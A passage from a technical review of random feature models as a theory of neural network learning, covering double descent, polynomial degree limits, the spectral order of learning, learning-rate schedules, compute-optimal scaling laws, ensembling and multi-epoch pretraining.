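For a strong mode, this quickly reaches its final value, 1/λ. For a very weak mode, it is approximately t, however small λ is. Stopping at time t therefore limits how much any mode can amplify noise. The derivation relies on some unproved assumptions, including Gaussian equivalence, but the final errors it predicts agreed with simulations in 5,000 dimensions.

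Their solution shows descents along three axes, the first of which is width. With ReLU features and P = 3d, the test error after very long training has the familiar peak at N = P. At training times between 1 and 10, in their units, there is no peak, and the error at widths near P is lower than at any later time.

Varying the number of examples, P, gives a similar result, except that there can be two peaks. Bodin and Macris used N = 2d features and a nearly linear activation function, with a linear part of 0.9 and a nonlinear part of 0.1. The N features then have d strong directions, and the rest are weak. One peak appears at P = d, when there are just enough examples to fit the strong directions, and another at P = N, when there are enough to fit all the directions. The peak at P = d develops first, as expected from the larger eigenvalues of the strong directions.

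Finally, the test error can fall, rise and fall again during training. This happens with N = 2P, noisy labels, large random initial readout weights and a small penalty. The bump lasts so long that it's only easy to see on a logarithmic time axis. Bodin and Macris compare it with a similar bump that Nakkiran and colleagues found over training epochs (passes through the training data) in a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Much wider models have no bump, but their test error can settle on a plateau and then drop to a lower one long after the training error has stopped changing.

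The resemblance is encouraging, but the two curves may have different causes. The ResNet's features change during training, and the bump in the random feature model depends on the chosen noise, initial weights and penalty.

### The model can learn only the linear part of the target

So far the target has been linear. If it also has a nonlinear part, Mei and Montanari's formula adds the variance of that part to the test error and counts that part as additional label noise. So in the proportional regime the model learns nothing about the nonlinear part, even if the model is very wide.

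To illustrate this, they compared three targets in 100 dimensions with 300 examples. All three contained the first input, x₁, plus a term with variance 0.5. That term was random noise in one target, a multiple of x₁² − 1 in another, and a multiple of x₁x₂ in the third. The three test-error curves were nearly the same.

The reason is the number of possible nonlinear terms. With d = 1,000, there are 500,500 quadratic ones. A model with 10,000 features can only represent functions in a space of at most 10,000 dimensions. Because the inputs have no special directions, the features don't tend to line up with the target's quadratic part, so on average they can capture at most 10,000/500,500, or 2%, of its variance. The same limit applies to the data, because 10,000 examples supply 10,000 equations for about 500,000 unknowns. The limits are even tighter for cubic terms, since there are about 167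 million of them.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, turned this into a theorem. If examples are unlimited and the width N lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a random feature model fits only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less. If the width is unlimited, the same limit holds with the number of examples P in place of N, and it applies to any kernel method whose kernel is unchanged when both inputs rotate together. The result holds for each individual target, not just the hardest one. For d = 1,000, the model fits only the linear part of the target until the width and the number of examples both approach the order of a million.

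Another test used a simple quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. In up to 100 dimensions, the random feature model did no better than a constant prediction. An ordinary two-layer network can approximate this function well with a number of units proportional to the input dimension d.

At the same width, a linearised network can learn polynomials one degree higher than a random feature model can, but with the same number of trained parameters, both models are limited to the same degree.

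How much this limit matters depends on the target. The nonlinear part of a single ReLU unit makes up 27% of its variance, so a random feature model with N between d and d² can't fit it with less than 27% error. When N is between d² and d³, the minimum error drops to 3.3%, because most of the nonlinear part is quadratic. A ReLU unit with large weights can be much harder to fit because, as Yehudai and Shamir point out in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), low-degree polynomials can't express it.

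### Learning in steps

Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem covers the ranges between powers of d. In *Random features and polynomial rules*, Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025) used methods from statistical physics to calculate what happens at the transitions between these ranges. In their theory, a random feature model is equivalent to a polynomial model with noise. The width sets the polynomial's highest degree, and the parts of the activation function above that degree act as noise.

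In one example, a model with 10,000 features learned to classify inputs of dimension d = 30 by the sign of a quadratic function. As the number of training examples P grew, the test error dropped near P = 30, as the model learned the linear terms, and near P = 450 (d²/2), as it learned the quadratic terms. The test error then rose to the usual peak at the interpolation threshold, P = 10,000. Simulations agreed with the theory over several orders of magnitude, although the fit near the peak was sometimes only qualitative.

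When a linear function replaced the quadratic one, the drop near 450 examples became another peak. With that much data, the model starts fitting quadratic terms but doesn't yet have enough examples to set them correctly to zero. Wider models were not always better. For the linear function, the best width was greater than the number of examples when there were 40, but smaller when there were 200 or 400.

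The activation function must also contain a component of the right degree. ReLU has no cubic component, and on a purely cubic task a ReLU model stayed at 50% error, the same as guessing, no matter how many examples it had. A model with ELU units, a smoother variant of ReLU, learned the task.

The model also learns in steps over training time. With isotropic inputs, a mode of degree k has an eigenvalue of order d^(−k), and Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the model therefore learns it after a time of order d^k. In 1,000 dimensions, quadratic terms take roughly 1,000 times as long to learn as linear ones. The quadratic terms act as noise until the model learns them, and each step can have its own overfitting peak and best stopping time.

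### What depends on isotropy

The peak at N = P doesn't depend on isotropy. Mixing and rescaling features doesn't change a least-squares fit, so the amplification factor below the threshold is the same for any covariance. But gradient descent is sensitive to scale, so the times of 12 and 380 units apply only to uncorrelated features with equal variance. Correlated features can have much weaker modes, which are slower to learn and slower to pick up noise.

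The ceiling on the degree depends heavily on isotropy, because the counting argument assumes that the inputs spread over all d dimensions and that the features favour none of them. If the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, far fewer quadratic terms matter, and Aguirre-López and colleagues expect this smaller intrinsic dimension to replace d. Training the hidden weights can also let a network exceed the ceiling, by turning its features towards the directions the target depends on.

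Models with isotropic inputs also don't reproduce one common feature of real learning curves, a gradual power-law decline whose exponent depends on the task. With unlimited data, the loss on uncorrelated features of variance 1 falls as exp(−2t) for every linear target. With limited data, the decay rates spread out according to the Marchenko-Pastur law, but the spread is the same in every direction, so the loss depends on the target only through its size. In noiseless linear regression with exactly as many examples as features, the test loss falls as a power law, as 1/√(2πt) for a target of variance 1, but the exponent is always 1/2. The exponent can depend on the task only if the covariance has a wide range of eigenvalues, such as the power-law spectra of natural images, and the target's power is spread across those modes.

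## How do correlations between input variables set the order of learning?

Correlated inputs make the features vary much more along some directions than others. Error decays faster along directions with larger covariance eigenvalues, so the model learns the directions one after another, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This order depends on the inputs and not on the target.

### Strong modes come first

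Suppose the feature eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ = k^(−b), and data is plentiful. The error along mode k then takes k^b units of time to shrink to 37% of its starting size. With b = 1.25, in the middle of the range that Levi and Oz measured for images, mode 1 takes one unit, mode 10 takes 18, mode 100 takes 316, and mode 1,000 takes about 5,600. By time t the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) modes, so it learns about six times as many modes if it trains ten times as long.

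With a flat spectrum, every mode takes one unit of time to learn, so no mode is learned before another. With nonlinear features of isotropic inputs, the model learns linear terms before quadratic ones, but there is still no order among the linear terms.

Levi and Oz measured the eigenvalues of the inputs, but the model's learning depends on the eigenvalues of its features. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) argue that the feature eigenvalues fall with the same exponent as the input eigenvalues when the inputs are Gaussian with b above 1 and the model has very many ReLU units.

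Mode k contributes λₖw*ₖ² to the variance of the target, where w*ₖ is the correct weight along that mode. This contribution is the target's power in the mode. Theorists usually assume that the power falls as k^(−a), where a is the task exponent. The loss then falls as t^(−(a−1)/b), because the remaining error is the total power in the modes that the model hasn't learned yet.

### What limited data does to the order

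Kramp and colleagues worked out what happens when the number of examples is limited. A "teacher" with fixed weights w*ₖ labels the examples, and a "student" with the same Gaussian features starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent. They include weight decay of strength ρ, and they model the randomness of practical training by adding random noise to the weights, with variance 2D per unit of time.

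With unlimited data the modes don't interact. With P examples, the average product of two uncorrelated features isn't exactly zero, so an error in one mode leaks into the gradient for another. Averaging over datasets gives a separate equation for each mode, which is the one from the first section with weight decay and noise added:

dvₖ/dt = −λₖ ∫ K(t − s) vₖ(s) ds + ρwₖ + ξₖ(t)

Here wₖ is the student's weight along mode k, and vₖ = w*ₖ − wₖ is the remaining error. The first term reduces the error. The second is weight decay, which pulls the weight towards zero and so increases the error. The third is noise.

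The memory function K describes an effect of memorisation. When the model makes an error on a training example, gradient descent shifts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. The model is then more accurate on this example than on a fresh one, so the example contributes less to further learning. K converts the error the model would have made without training on the example into the error it actually makes. It consists of an instantaneous spike of size 1, which is the ordinary gradient, and then a negative tail, through which earlier errors weaken the current gradient.

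To calculate K, let K̂(z) be the integral of K(t) exp(−zt), which roughly adds up K over times up to 1/z. Without weight decay, it satisfies

1/K̂(z) = 1 + (1/P) Σ λₖ/(z + λₖK̂(z))

For a flat spectrum, this is the equation that gave the Marchenko-Pastur law. When examples far outnumber modes, the sum is negligible and K̂ is 1.

Limited data slows the weak modes most, but it doesn't change the order of learning. On the time scale 1/λₖ, mode k behaves roughly as if its eigenvalue were λₖK̂(λₖ). For 1,000 modes, 2,000 examples and b = 1.25, the equation gives an effective eigenvalue that is 0.2% smaller than λₖ for mode 1, 10% smaller for mode 100, and about a third smaller for mode 1,000.

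Setting z = 0 gives K̂(0) = 1 − N/P, whatever the eigenvalues. A mode's average error, summed over the whole of training, is therefore 1/(1 − N/P) times what it would be with unlimited data. In the example, this factor is 2 for every mode. Mode 1 hardly slows down at first, so its extra error must be a small remainder that lasts until the weak modes settle. Kramp and colleagues describe this as slowly learned modes holding back all the others.

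The noise ξₖ has two sources, and its average product at times t and s is

⟨ξₖ(t)ξₖ(s)⟩ = 2D δ(t − s) + (λₖ/P) E(t, s)

The first part comes from the random kicks, and the δ means that kicks at different times are independent. The second comes from the other modes. E(t, s) is the average product of the model's errors on the same training example at times t and s. Most of that error usually belongs to modes other than k, and over a limited sample its effect on mode k doesn't quite average out. The noise and the errors increase each other, so one has to solve for both together. The solution also gives the test loss, which is half the sum of the average λₖvₖ².

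Kramp and colleagues checked this against simulations with 100 modes, 100 examples and b = 1.5, averaged over 100,000 random datasets. This is a demanding test because the plain exponentials fail badly at N = P. The simulated modes approached the teacher in order of their eigenvalues, as predicted, and the test loss fell and then rose again. But the simulated features were Gaussian and the examples independent, so the agreement supports the mathematics but does not show that the assumptions hold for real data.

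### Why it helps to stop early

The test loss has two parts. The bias comes from each mode's average error and falls throughout training. The variance comes from the random spread around that average, and it grows.

The trade-off is easiest to see when examples are plentiful and there is no weight decay. In that case, mode k contributes

½[λₖw*ₖ² exp(−2λₖt) + D(1 − exp(−2λₖt))]

to the test loss. Its contribution starts at half its power and ends at D/2. Training therefore improves a mode only if the target's power in it is greater than D. The strong modes usually pass this test and learn first. Later in training, the model mostly works on modes that add more noise than signal, and the best time to stop is when the losses from these modes start to outweigh the remaining gains.

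If the teacher's weights all have a typical size of 1, so that the power in mode k is λₖ, the best stopping time is

t* = (b − 1)/(2bD)

This depends only on the noise and the spectral exponent, not on the number of modes or examples. Kramp and colleagues found the same in their units, where the loss is a sum over examples rather than an average.

For b = 1.5 and D = 0.001, the formula gives t* = 167. With 1,000 modes, the test loss starts at 1.27, drops to 0.15 at t*, and rises to 0.50 if training continues to the end. The formula assumes infinitely many modes. With 1,000 modes, the minimum comes later, near t = 230, but the loss there is almost the same.

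If the spectrum is flat, every mode has equal power, and data is plentiful, all modes improve or get worse together, so it is best either to train to the end or not to train at all. Early stopping helped in the previous section's isotropic examples only because limited data had spread out the eigenvalues.

In the simulations, the best stopping time was proportional to 1/D, as the formula predicts. The predicted loss at that time was less accurate because the number of modes was finite. Stronger weight decay limited the rise in test loss late in training but hardly changed the position or depth of the minimum.

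### Small batches

So far, the model has used all of its training examples at every moment. In practice, most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch at each step. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, solved the model for this case, with a fresh batch of m examples at every step. If η is the learning rate (the step size) and cₖ is the average squared error of the weight along mode k, one step changes cₖ to

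(1 − ηλₖ)²cₖ + (η²/m)λₖ²cₖ + (η²/m)λₖ Σⱼ λⱼcⱼ

The first term is ordinary gradient descent, and the other two are noise from the choice of batch. The last term spreads the total error of all modes over each mode, much as E did above. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce both noise terms.

This noise makes learning very slow when the spectrum is flat. With 1,000 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and one example per step, the best learning rate is about 0.001, and the loss takes about 2,300 steps to fall by 90%, whatever the target. Above a learning rate of about 0.002, the loss grows without limit. For b = 1.25 and λ₁ = 1, the corresponding bound is about 0.85. Training can still be unstable below that bound, but correlated features allow far larger steps because only a few contribute much noise.

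### The best learning-rate schedule

If the labels are noisy, a constant learning rate has a built-in conflict. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, show that after T steps the loss exceeds its minimum by roughly

(ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + σ²η/m

where σ² is the variance of the noise and constant factors are left out. The first part is the error in weak modes that the model hasn't reached, and it calls for a high learning rate. The second is the jitter that the noisy steps cause, and it calls for a low one. A schedule can start high and end low, so Bordelon and Mori used optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole course of action at once, to find the schedule with the lowest loss at step T.

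The answer depends on whether the target's power falls faster than the eigenvalues. If it does (a > b), they call the task easy, and the best learning rate is proportional to

T^(b/a − 1) (1 − t/T)^(2b − 1)

It declines throughout training and reaches zero at the end. Longer runs should also start from a lower rate.

If the target's power falls more slowly than the eigenvalues (a < b), the task is hard because more of the target lies in weak modes. The best schedule then keeps the learning rate at its highest stable value for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Some developers of language models already use a similar schedule, "warmup-stable-decay", but the optimal one has no warmup.

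For a = 3.5 and b = 5, a hard task, training 100 times longer cuts the excess loss by a factor of 4.6 with the best constant learning rate and 10 with the best schedule. For b = 2, an easy task, the factors are 13 and 27. Numerical solutions with 500 modes agreed with the exponents used to calculate these factors.

Any schedule that starts at the right level and falls to zero fast enough at the end gives the same exponent. But a learning rate that decays as a power of t, regardless of when training ends, does no better than the best constant rate, so one has to choose the length of the run in advance.

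Raising the batch size during training can replace lowering the learning rate. For easy tasks, this reaches the same loss with the same number of examples in fewer steps. For hard tasks, Bordelon and Mori found numerically that a well-chosen schedule for momentum, which averages recent gradients, improves the exponent further, but they have no formula for the improvement.

### Do real networks learn in this order?

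The mildest test is to keep the random feature model but replace the Gaussian data with real images. Bordelon and Pehlevan passed handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and CIFAR-10 photographs through 4,000 random ReLU features and trained the readout with SGD. One task was to tell eights from nines. The loss fell roughly as a power law, and the theory predicted it closely for different learning rates, batch sizes and noise levels, using the measured eigenvalues and the target's power in each mode. The model learned much more slowly from isotropic inputs with 784 dimensions, as many as a digit image has pixels.

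A Gaussian theory works on images even though they are far from Gaussian. Bordelon and Pehlevan prove that when every batch is freshly drawn, the average loss depends on the features only through their covariance and their fourth moments, the average products of four features. For random ReLU features of the digits, the fourth moments were close to those of a Gaussian with the same covariance. So the images' higher-order correlations had little effect on the speed of learning here, although they can still affect which modes the target lies in.

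As a harder test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained all the weights of ReLU networks of width 500 and various depths on the digits. They estimated the exponents a and b from the neural tangent kernel on 10,000 images, and the rates at which they predicted the test loss would fall matched those of the trained networks. Deeper networks learned faster, and their kernels had a smaller b, while a was nearly the same at every depth. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, learned faster than a fully connected one. Here the difference was in the target, whose power fell faster across the convolutional network's modes.

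These results are encouraging, but they cover only networks close to the lazy regime, where the theory should work. They are also indirect evidence that the modes are learned in order. The predicted slope assumes this order, but Bordelon and Pehlevan compared only the total loss and didn't track individual modes.

Learning-rate schedules provide another indirect test of the theory. Bordelon and Mori used SGD to train a ResNet on CIFAR-5M, a much larger set of CIFAR-like images. With a constant learning rate, the best rate was lower for longer runs. With a schedule that decayed to zero, the best starting rate stayed about the same, as the theory predicts for a hard task. They also trained a language model with 125 million parameters (not counting its word embeddings) on web text. Its best starting rate was lower for longer runs even when the schedule decayed, as the theory predicts for an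 easy task.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, particularly for the language model. Bordelon and Mori didn't measure a and b for either network. Earlier kernel measurements suggest that the ResNet task should be hard, but the language task is classified as easy based on the same behaviour that the theory is supposed to explain. The language model was also trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and the theory doesn't cover this.

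### Tracking the order inside language models

Nikolaou and colleagues measured more directly where in the spectrum a network is learning. Their measure, the spectral position, is a weighted average of the neural tangent kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by their sum. For a squared loss, each mode's weight is its share of the remaining training loss. The spectral position is near 1 when the error lies in a dominant mode and near 0 when it lies in weak ones.

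In the two-feature example from the first section, the eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 are 90% and 10% of the total. At the start, 90% of the loss is in the strong mode, so the spectral position is 0.82. After one unit of time, most of the remaining loss is in the weak mode, and the spectral position is 0.31. It approaches 0.1 as training continues.

Computing the kernel of a language model directly would take far too much computation. But the spectral position also equals the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, divided by the product of the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and the total squared gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. Researchers can estimate all three during training. Nikolaou and colleagues first checked the method on untrained random feature models with 5,000 units and 10,000 Gaussian inputs. Over 100 random draws, the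 average matched the theory for spectral exponents from 1 to 3.

They then trained eight language models (1.2 million to 134 million parameters) on two million short stories, and seven models (0.1 million to 12.5 million parameters) to predict the next pixel in small greyscale images. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It flattened out in the smaller models, while the larger ones reached lower values and lower losses. Image classifiers behaved similarly, including under a parameterisation designed to keep the amount of feature learning constant across widths.

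The falling spectral position fits the idea that networks learn strong modes first and weak ones later, but the modes of these networks change during training. A larger network could also have a lower spectral position without having learned more, if its kernel is spread over more modes. In the random feature models that Nikolaou and colleagues used as a check, the measure's starting value is roughly one over the effective number of modes.

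Separating these explanations requires looking at the modes themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for a model with 3.8 million parameters, using one story and only 40 of the 4,096 entries in the model's vocabulary. After training, the error had shifted only moderately towards modes with smaller eigenvalues. They attribute the shift's modest size to the small sample, which is plausible but untested.

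Their measurements also show where the random feature model gets the timing of learning wrong. The model's eigenvalues are fixed, so weak modes stay slow to learn however long it trains. In the fully trained networks, the total squared gradient of the outputs grew during training, which offset about a factor of ten of the slowdown. This total stayed constant when they froze random hidden layers and trained only the last layer.

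## What does the model predict as parameters, data and training time grow?

A neural network's test loss usually falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, and developers use them to decide how large a model to train on a given budget. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reports that for language models, the exponents for parameters and for text are both below about 0.1, so ten times as much text cuts the loss by at most about 20%.

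Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, reproduced this behaviour with random features and data whose covariance eigenvalues follow a power law. In their model, the loss falls with the same exponent whether width or the number of examples grows, and with some regularisation it is best to increase the two in equal proportion. The power law ends once either number exceeds the number of underlying variables that generate the data. Maloney and colleagues solved only for the weights at the end of training, so their model doesn't include training time.

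Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) added training time as a variable in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. Their model predicts the test loss for any combination of width N, number of examples P and training time t.

### A student that sees only mixtures

The setup has a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the data using infinitely many uncorrelated features ψ₁, ψ₂, …, which stand for the modes of an infinitely wide lazy network. Feature k has variance λₖ = k^(−b), and the target's power in it falls as k^(−a), as in the previous section.

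A network of finite width has only N features, and each is a mixture of the teacher's features. The mixing coefficients of a real network are generally unknown, so Bordelon and colleagues draw them at random. Student feature i is the sum of Aᵢₖψₖ over all k, where the A's are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 that stay fixed during training. As N grows, the student's kernel approaches the teacher's.

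Let v be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the weights that the student effectively puts on the ψ's. Gradient descent changes it according to

dv/dt = −(AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/P) v

Here Ψ is the table of feature values, with one row for each of the P examples, and the superscript T swaps a table's rows and columns. The right-hand bracket is the covariance measured on the training set, and the left-hand bracket comes from the random mixing. With unlimited examples and unlimited width, the right-hand bracket becomes a table with the λ's on its diagonal, the left-hand bracket drops out, and each mode follows its own exponential.

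With limited width, multiplying by AᵀA can only produce results in an N-dimensional space, so v can move in only N directions however long training lasts. Limited data does something similar. P examples can reveal an error in at most P directions, and an error in any other direction produces no gradient. In both cases the directions that the student can learn line up roughly with the strongest modes. So the student learns about the top k* modes and misses the rest, and its loss is roughly the target's power in the modes it misses:

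loss ≈ Σ k^(−a) over k > k*, which is proportional to k*^(−(a−1))

For width, k* is proportional to N, and for data it is proportional to P. For training time it is t^(1/b), because mode k takes a time of about k^b to learn. Whichever gives the smallest k* is the bottleneck, and the loss then falls as

- t^(−(a−1)/b) if time is short,
- P^(−(a−1)) if data is short,
- N^(−(a−1)) if width is short.

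The exponent for time differs from those for data and parameters because each additional example or student feature lets the model learn roughly one more mode, while each new mode takes longer to learn than the one before it.

Bordelon and colleagues simulated the case a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, where the exponents are 0.4 for time and 0.5 for data and width. Ten times the training time therefore cuts the loss by a factor of 2.5, and ten times the width cuts it by a factor of 3.2. The simulations followed the theory closely and showed that the exponent for width appears only late in training. Early on, a finite width adds a correction proportional to 1/N for every task, and a finite dataset adds one proportional to 1/P. These corrections grow as training continues.

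### Scarcity acts like a penalty on the weights

The cut-off at k* is really a gradual one, and Atanasov and colleagues give a neat way to see its shape. Start with ridge regression on unlimited data, with a penalty ρ on large weights. The penalty shrinks the weight along mode k to a fraction λₖ/(λₖ + ρ) of its correct value, so it barely touches strong modes and nearly erases weak ones. With limited examples and limited random features, the same formula holds on average if one replaces ρ with a larger penalty κ:

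κ (1 − n/P)(1 − n/N) = ρ, where n = Σ λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

The number n counts the modes the model learns, with partly learned modes counted as fractions. Sampling examples and random mixing each multiply the covariance by noise, and each contributes one bracket. Physicists call this kind of step renormalisation, which means leaving out details they can't track and changing the value of a parameter to make up for it.

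Bordelon and colleagues' equations for the training dynamics have the same structure. They contain the memory function of Kramp and colleagues and a counterpart with N in place of P. Stopping training at time t has roughly the same effect as a penalty of size 1/t.

If there is no penalty, ρ is 0 and one of the brackets must be zero. So n equals the smaller of N and P, and κ stays above zero. With N = 1,000, b = 1.25 and unlimited data and time, κ is about 0.0011. The student then learns 98% of the weight along mode 10, half along mode 234 and 14% along mode 1,000, and the fractions over all modes add up to 1,000. For a = 1.5, the student fails to explain 6.6% of the target's variance, compared with 3.3% when N = 4,000.

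The same equation shows that the exponent for data is the smaller of a − 1 and 2b. Even a strong mode keeps an error of about κ/λₖ times its weight, and κ shrinks as P^(−b) when data is the limiting resource. The loss contains the square of this error, which falls as P^(−2b). If the target lies almost entirely in strong modes, so that a − 1 exceeds 2b, this term is larger than the loss from the weak modes not yet learned.

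Bordelon and colleagues give the same formula for the width exponent, min(a − 1, 2b), but their derivation counts only the average error. Each random draw of the mixing coefficients also adds a spread around that average, and in strong modes this spread falls only as N^(−b). Including this spread changes the exponent to min(a − 1, b). The two versions agree unless a > b + 1, so the worked example isn't affected. Bordelon and colleagues say that natural data rarely satisfy a > 2b + 1.

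Adding more of a resource that is already plentiful still helps a little. If the number of features N is far above the number of training examples P, the loss approaches a floor that depends on P, and the gap to the floor shrinks as 1/N on any task. Atanasov and colleagues call this kind of scaling variance-limited and the task-dependent kind resolution-limited. They also found a regime in which the randomness of the features limits the loss even though N is larger than P. In this regime, which can start long before P reaches N, extra examples reduce the loss less than we would expect from the rank argument.

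### Splitting a compute budget

Suppose fresh data is plentiful. The cost of training is then proportional to the width times the number of steps, C = Nt. It is wasteful to train a narrow model long after it has learned everything it can, or to stop a wide one after it has learned only a few modes. The best split makes the two bottlenecks equal, which means t^(1/b) = N, or t = N^b. Substituting this into C = Nt gives, as long as a is below b + 1,

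N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), loss ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(1+b))

For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the best width grows with compute C as C^0.44, the best training time grows as C^0.56, and the loss falls as C^(−0.22). With ten times the compute, the best choice is a model 2.8 times as wide, trained for 3.6 times as long, which lowers the loss by 40%. Halving the loss takes about 23 times the compute.

A slightly wrong split between width and training time raises the loss only a little. If we ignore constant factors and add the two bottleneck terms, a budget of C = 10⁹ gives a best width of about 10,000, a training time of about 100,000 and a loss of 0.020. Setting width and training time equal gives a loss of 0.0215. The relative penalty grows slowly with the budget, because the loss under an equal split falls as C^(−0.2), only slightly slower than under the best split.

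Bordelon and colleagues note that language models show a small asymmetry of this kind, and simple fully connected networks on images show a larger one. This fits the theory, but many theories would predict some asymmetry. A sharper test used linearised ResNets to classify CIFAR-5M images as animals or objects. Their kernel had b of about 2.0 and a of about 1.15, so the theory predicts that loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), and the linearised networks matched this prediction. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Networks with all their weights trained improved much faster.

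### What changes for easy tasks

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied nearly the same model but trained it with SGD, using a small batch of fresh examples at each step and a constant learning rate. The noise from these batches, which the calculation above ignores, can determine the best split. The random mixing can also determine it, because it spreads a little of the signal from the strong modes over the student's weak directions, where the student learns it slowly. The loss from this spread signal falls as t^(−(1−1/b))/N.

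Their formulas imply three cases when b is above 1 and the labels have no noise.

| Task | What limits the loss | Best width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < b + 1 | Number of features | C^(1/(1+b)) | C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)) |
| b + 1 < a < 2b | Signal spread over weak directions | C^((a−b)/a) | C^(−(a−1)/a) |
| a > 2b | SGD noise | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2b))) |

Hard tasks, those with much of the target in weak modes, are in the top row, where Paquette and colleagues agree with Bordelon and colleagues. In the bottom row, the SGD noise falls as t^(−(2−1/b)), one power of t faster than the spread-out signal. The two terms are equal when N = t, so the best width is the square root of the compute for any a and b in this range.

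The full map has a fourth phase and several subphases, which appear when b is below 1. The spectrum is then so flat that the learning rate has to shrink as the number of input variables grows.

Paquette and colleagues tested a case on the border between the two lower rows, with b = 1.4 and a = 2.8, on models with up to 12,800 parameters. The predicted exponent for the best width was 0.5, and two ways of fitting it gave 0.508 and 0.525. For the loss, the predicted exponent was 0.643 and the fitted exponent was 0.648.

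They present the square-root rule, which holds over a large part of their map, as theoretical support for the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that rule in 2022 through experiments on language models, and it says that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. The support depends on where real tasks lie on the map. The CIFAR-5M task above, with b near 2.0 and a near 1.15, lies in the top row, where the best width would grow only as the cube root of compute.

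### One wide model or several narrow ones

Ensembling means training several smaller models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions, instead of training one large model. In the random feature model, this amounts to training E students with different mixing coefficients. Averaging reduces the variance caused by the random mixing but doesn't change the bias.

With unlimited data, E students of width N have a loss of

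bias(N) + variance(N)/E

Training an ensemble of E students of width N takes as much compute as training one student of width EN for the same time. The ensemble can have lower variance, but the wide student has lower bias because it can learn more modes. In simulations by Bordelon and colleagues, the difference in bias matters more, so the wide student has lower test error.

When a = 1.5, b = 1.25 and training runs to the end, bias makes up 60% of the loss of a single student of width N. An ensemble of four such students has 70% of the single student's loss (60% from bias and 10% from variance), while one student of width 4N has 50% (30% from bias and 20% from variance). An infinite ensemble would still have 60%, which a single student reaches at width 2.8N. Bordelon and colleagues offer this as an explanation for 2023 experiments by Vyas and colleagues, in which ensembles of networks gained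 less on large datasets than larger networks did.

The argument assumes unlimited data. If the number of examples P is smaller than the model's width N, the bias depends mainly on P, which widening the model does not change. For isotropic features, Bordelon and colleagues find that an infinite ensemble of students with N above P does as well as a single infinitely wide student.

### When the same data comes round again

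A model that sees each example only once can't overfit in the usual sense, because every batch is new to it and its training loss equals its test loss on average. Once it sees examples again, its test loss rises above its training loss. In the theory, this gap is proportional to 1/P early in training, where P is the number of training examples, and grows as the model reuses the data.

When the amount of data is fixed, widening the model stops being a reliable way to improve it. Bordelon and colleagues trained students of increasing width on P = 128 examples, with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. Wider students learned faster, but their test loss levelled off at a value set by the data. For students with more than 128 features, training loss fell exponentially towards zero while test loss stayed level.

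Language models can behave similarly. When Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text without repetition, wider models always did better. When the models trained repeatedly on 5 million tokens, the wider ones could overfit and do worse.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out what happens when a model trains for many epochs. They expect the supply of text, rather than compute, to limit language models in the near future. Their student models train on the same batches in the same order in every epoch, and the theory tracks how the errors in one epoch depend on those in earlier ones.

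The earlier rule for splitting compute, derived for fresh data, still works up to roughly C = P^(b+1), where C is compute and P is the number of examples. At that point the best width under the rule, which grows as C^(1/(1+b)), reaches the number of examples. Reusing examples hardly matters below this limit, but above it overfitting can change the best split.

Yang and colleagues studied the worst case, N = P, without label noise. After a time of about P^b, the expected test loss of a single student grows as √t. This extends the result of √t growth at N = P for isotropic features. Away from N = P, the growth eventually stops.

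All of the growth is variance, so an ensemble of E students reduces it by a factor of E. If a is greater than b, the gap between the error that all the students share and its floor shrinks as t^(−1/2), while the part of the error that differs between students contributes √t/E. The two balance when t is proportional to E. For a fixed dataset and fixed width, compute C is proportional to E times t, so the number of students and the training time should each grow as √C, and the loss approaches its floor as C^(−1/4). If a is less than b, the shared error reaches its lowest value at a finite time. Training past that time doesn't help, so all the extra compute should go into more students.

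Yang and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way by training transformers on small subsets of FineWeb, a collection of web text. On corpora of 10 million to 100 million tokens, a model with 85 million parameters reached its lowest validation loss after 9 to 14 epochs. Its validation loss then rose while its training loss kept falling. Larger models overfitted sooner. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest.

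Ensembles did better here than wider models. Doubling the width of an 85-million-parameter model quadruples its parameters, so training the wider model uses the same budget as training four of the original size. An ensemble of those four beat the wider model by 0.16 nats per token on validation text. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) Across six model sizes, ensembles of four beat comparable single models by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

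So the advice from 2024 reverses when the data is fixed and the model sees it many times. But the evidence comes from small models, and the single models were trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which might have reduced their overfitting and narrowed the gap. The theory also gets only the direction right for how the best number of epochs changes with the ensemble size E. The best number grew roughly as E^0.27, while the theory gives an exponent of 1, 2/3 or 0, depending on a and b. The measured exponent is based on ensembles of one to four models.

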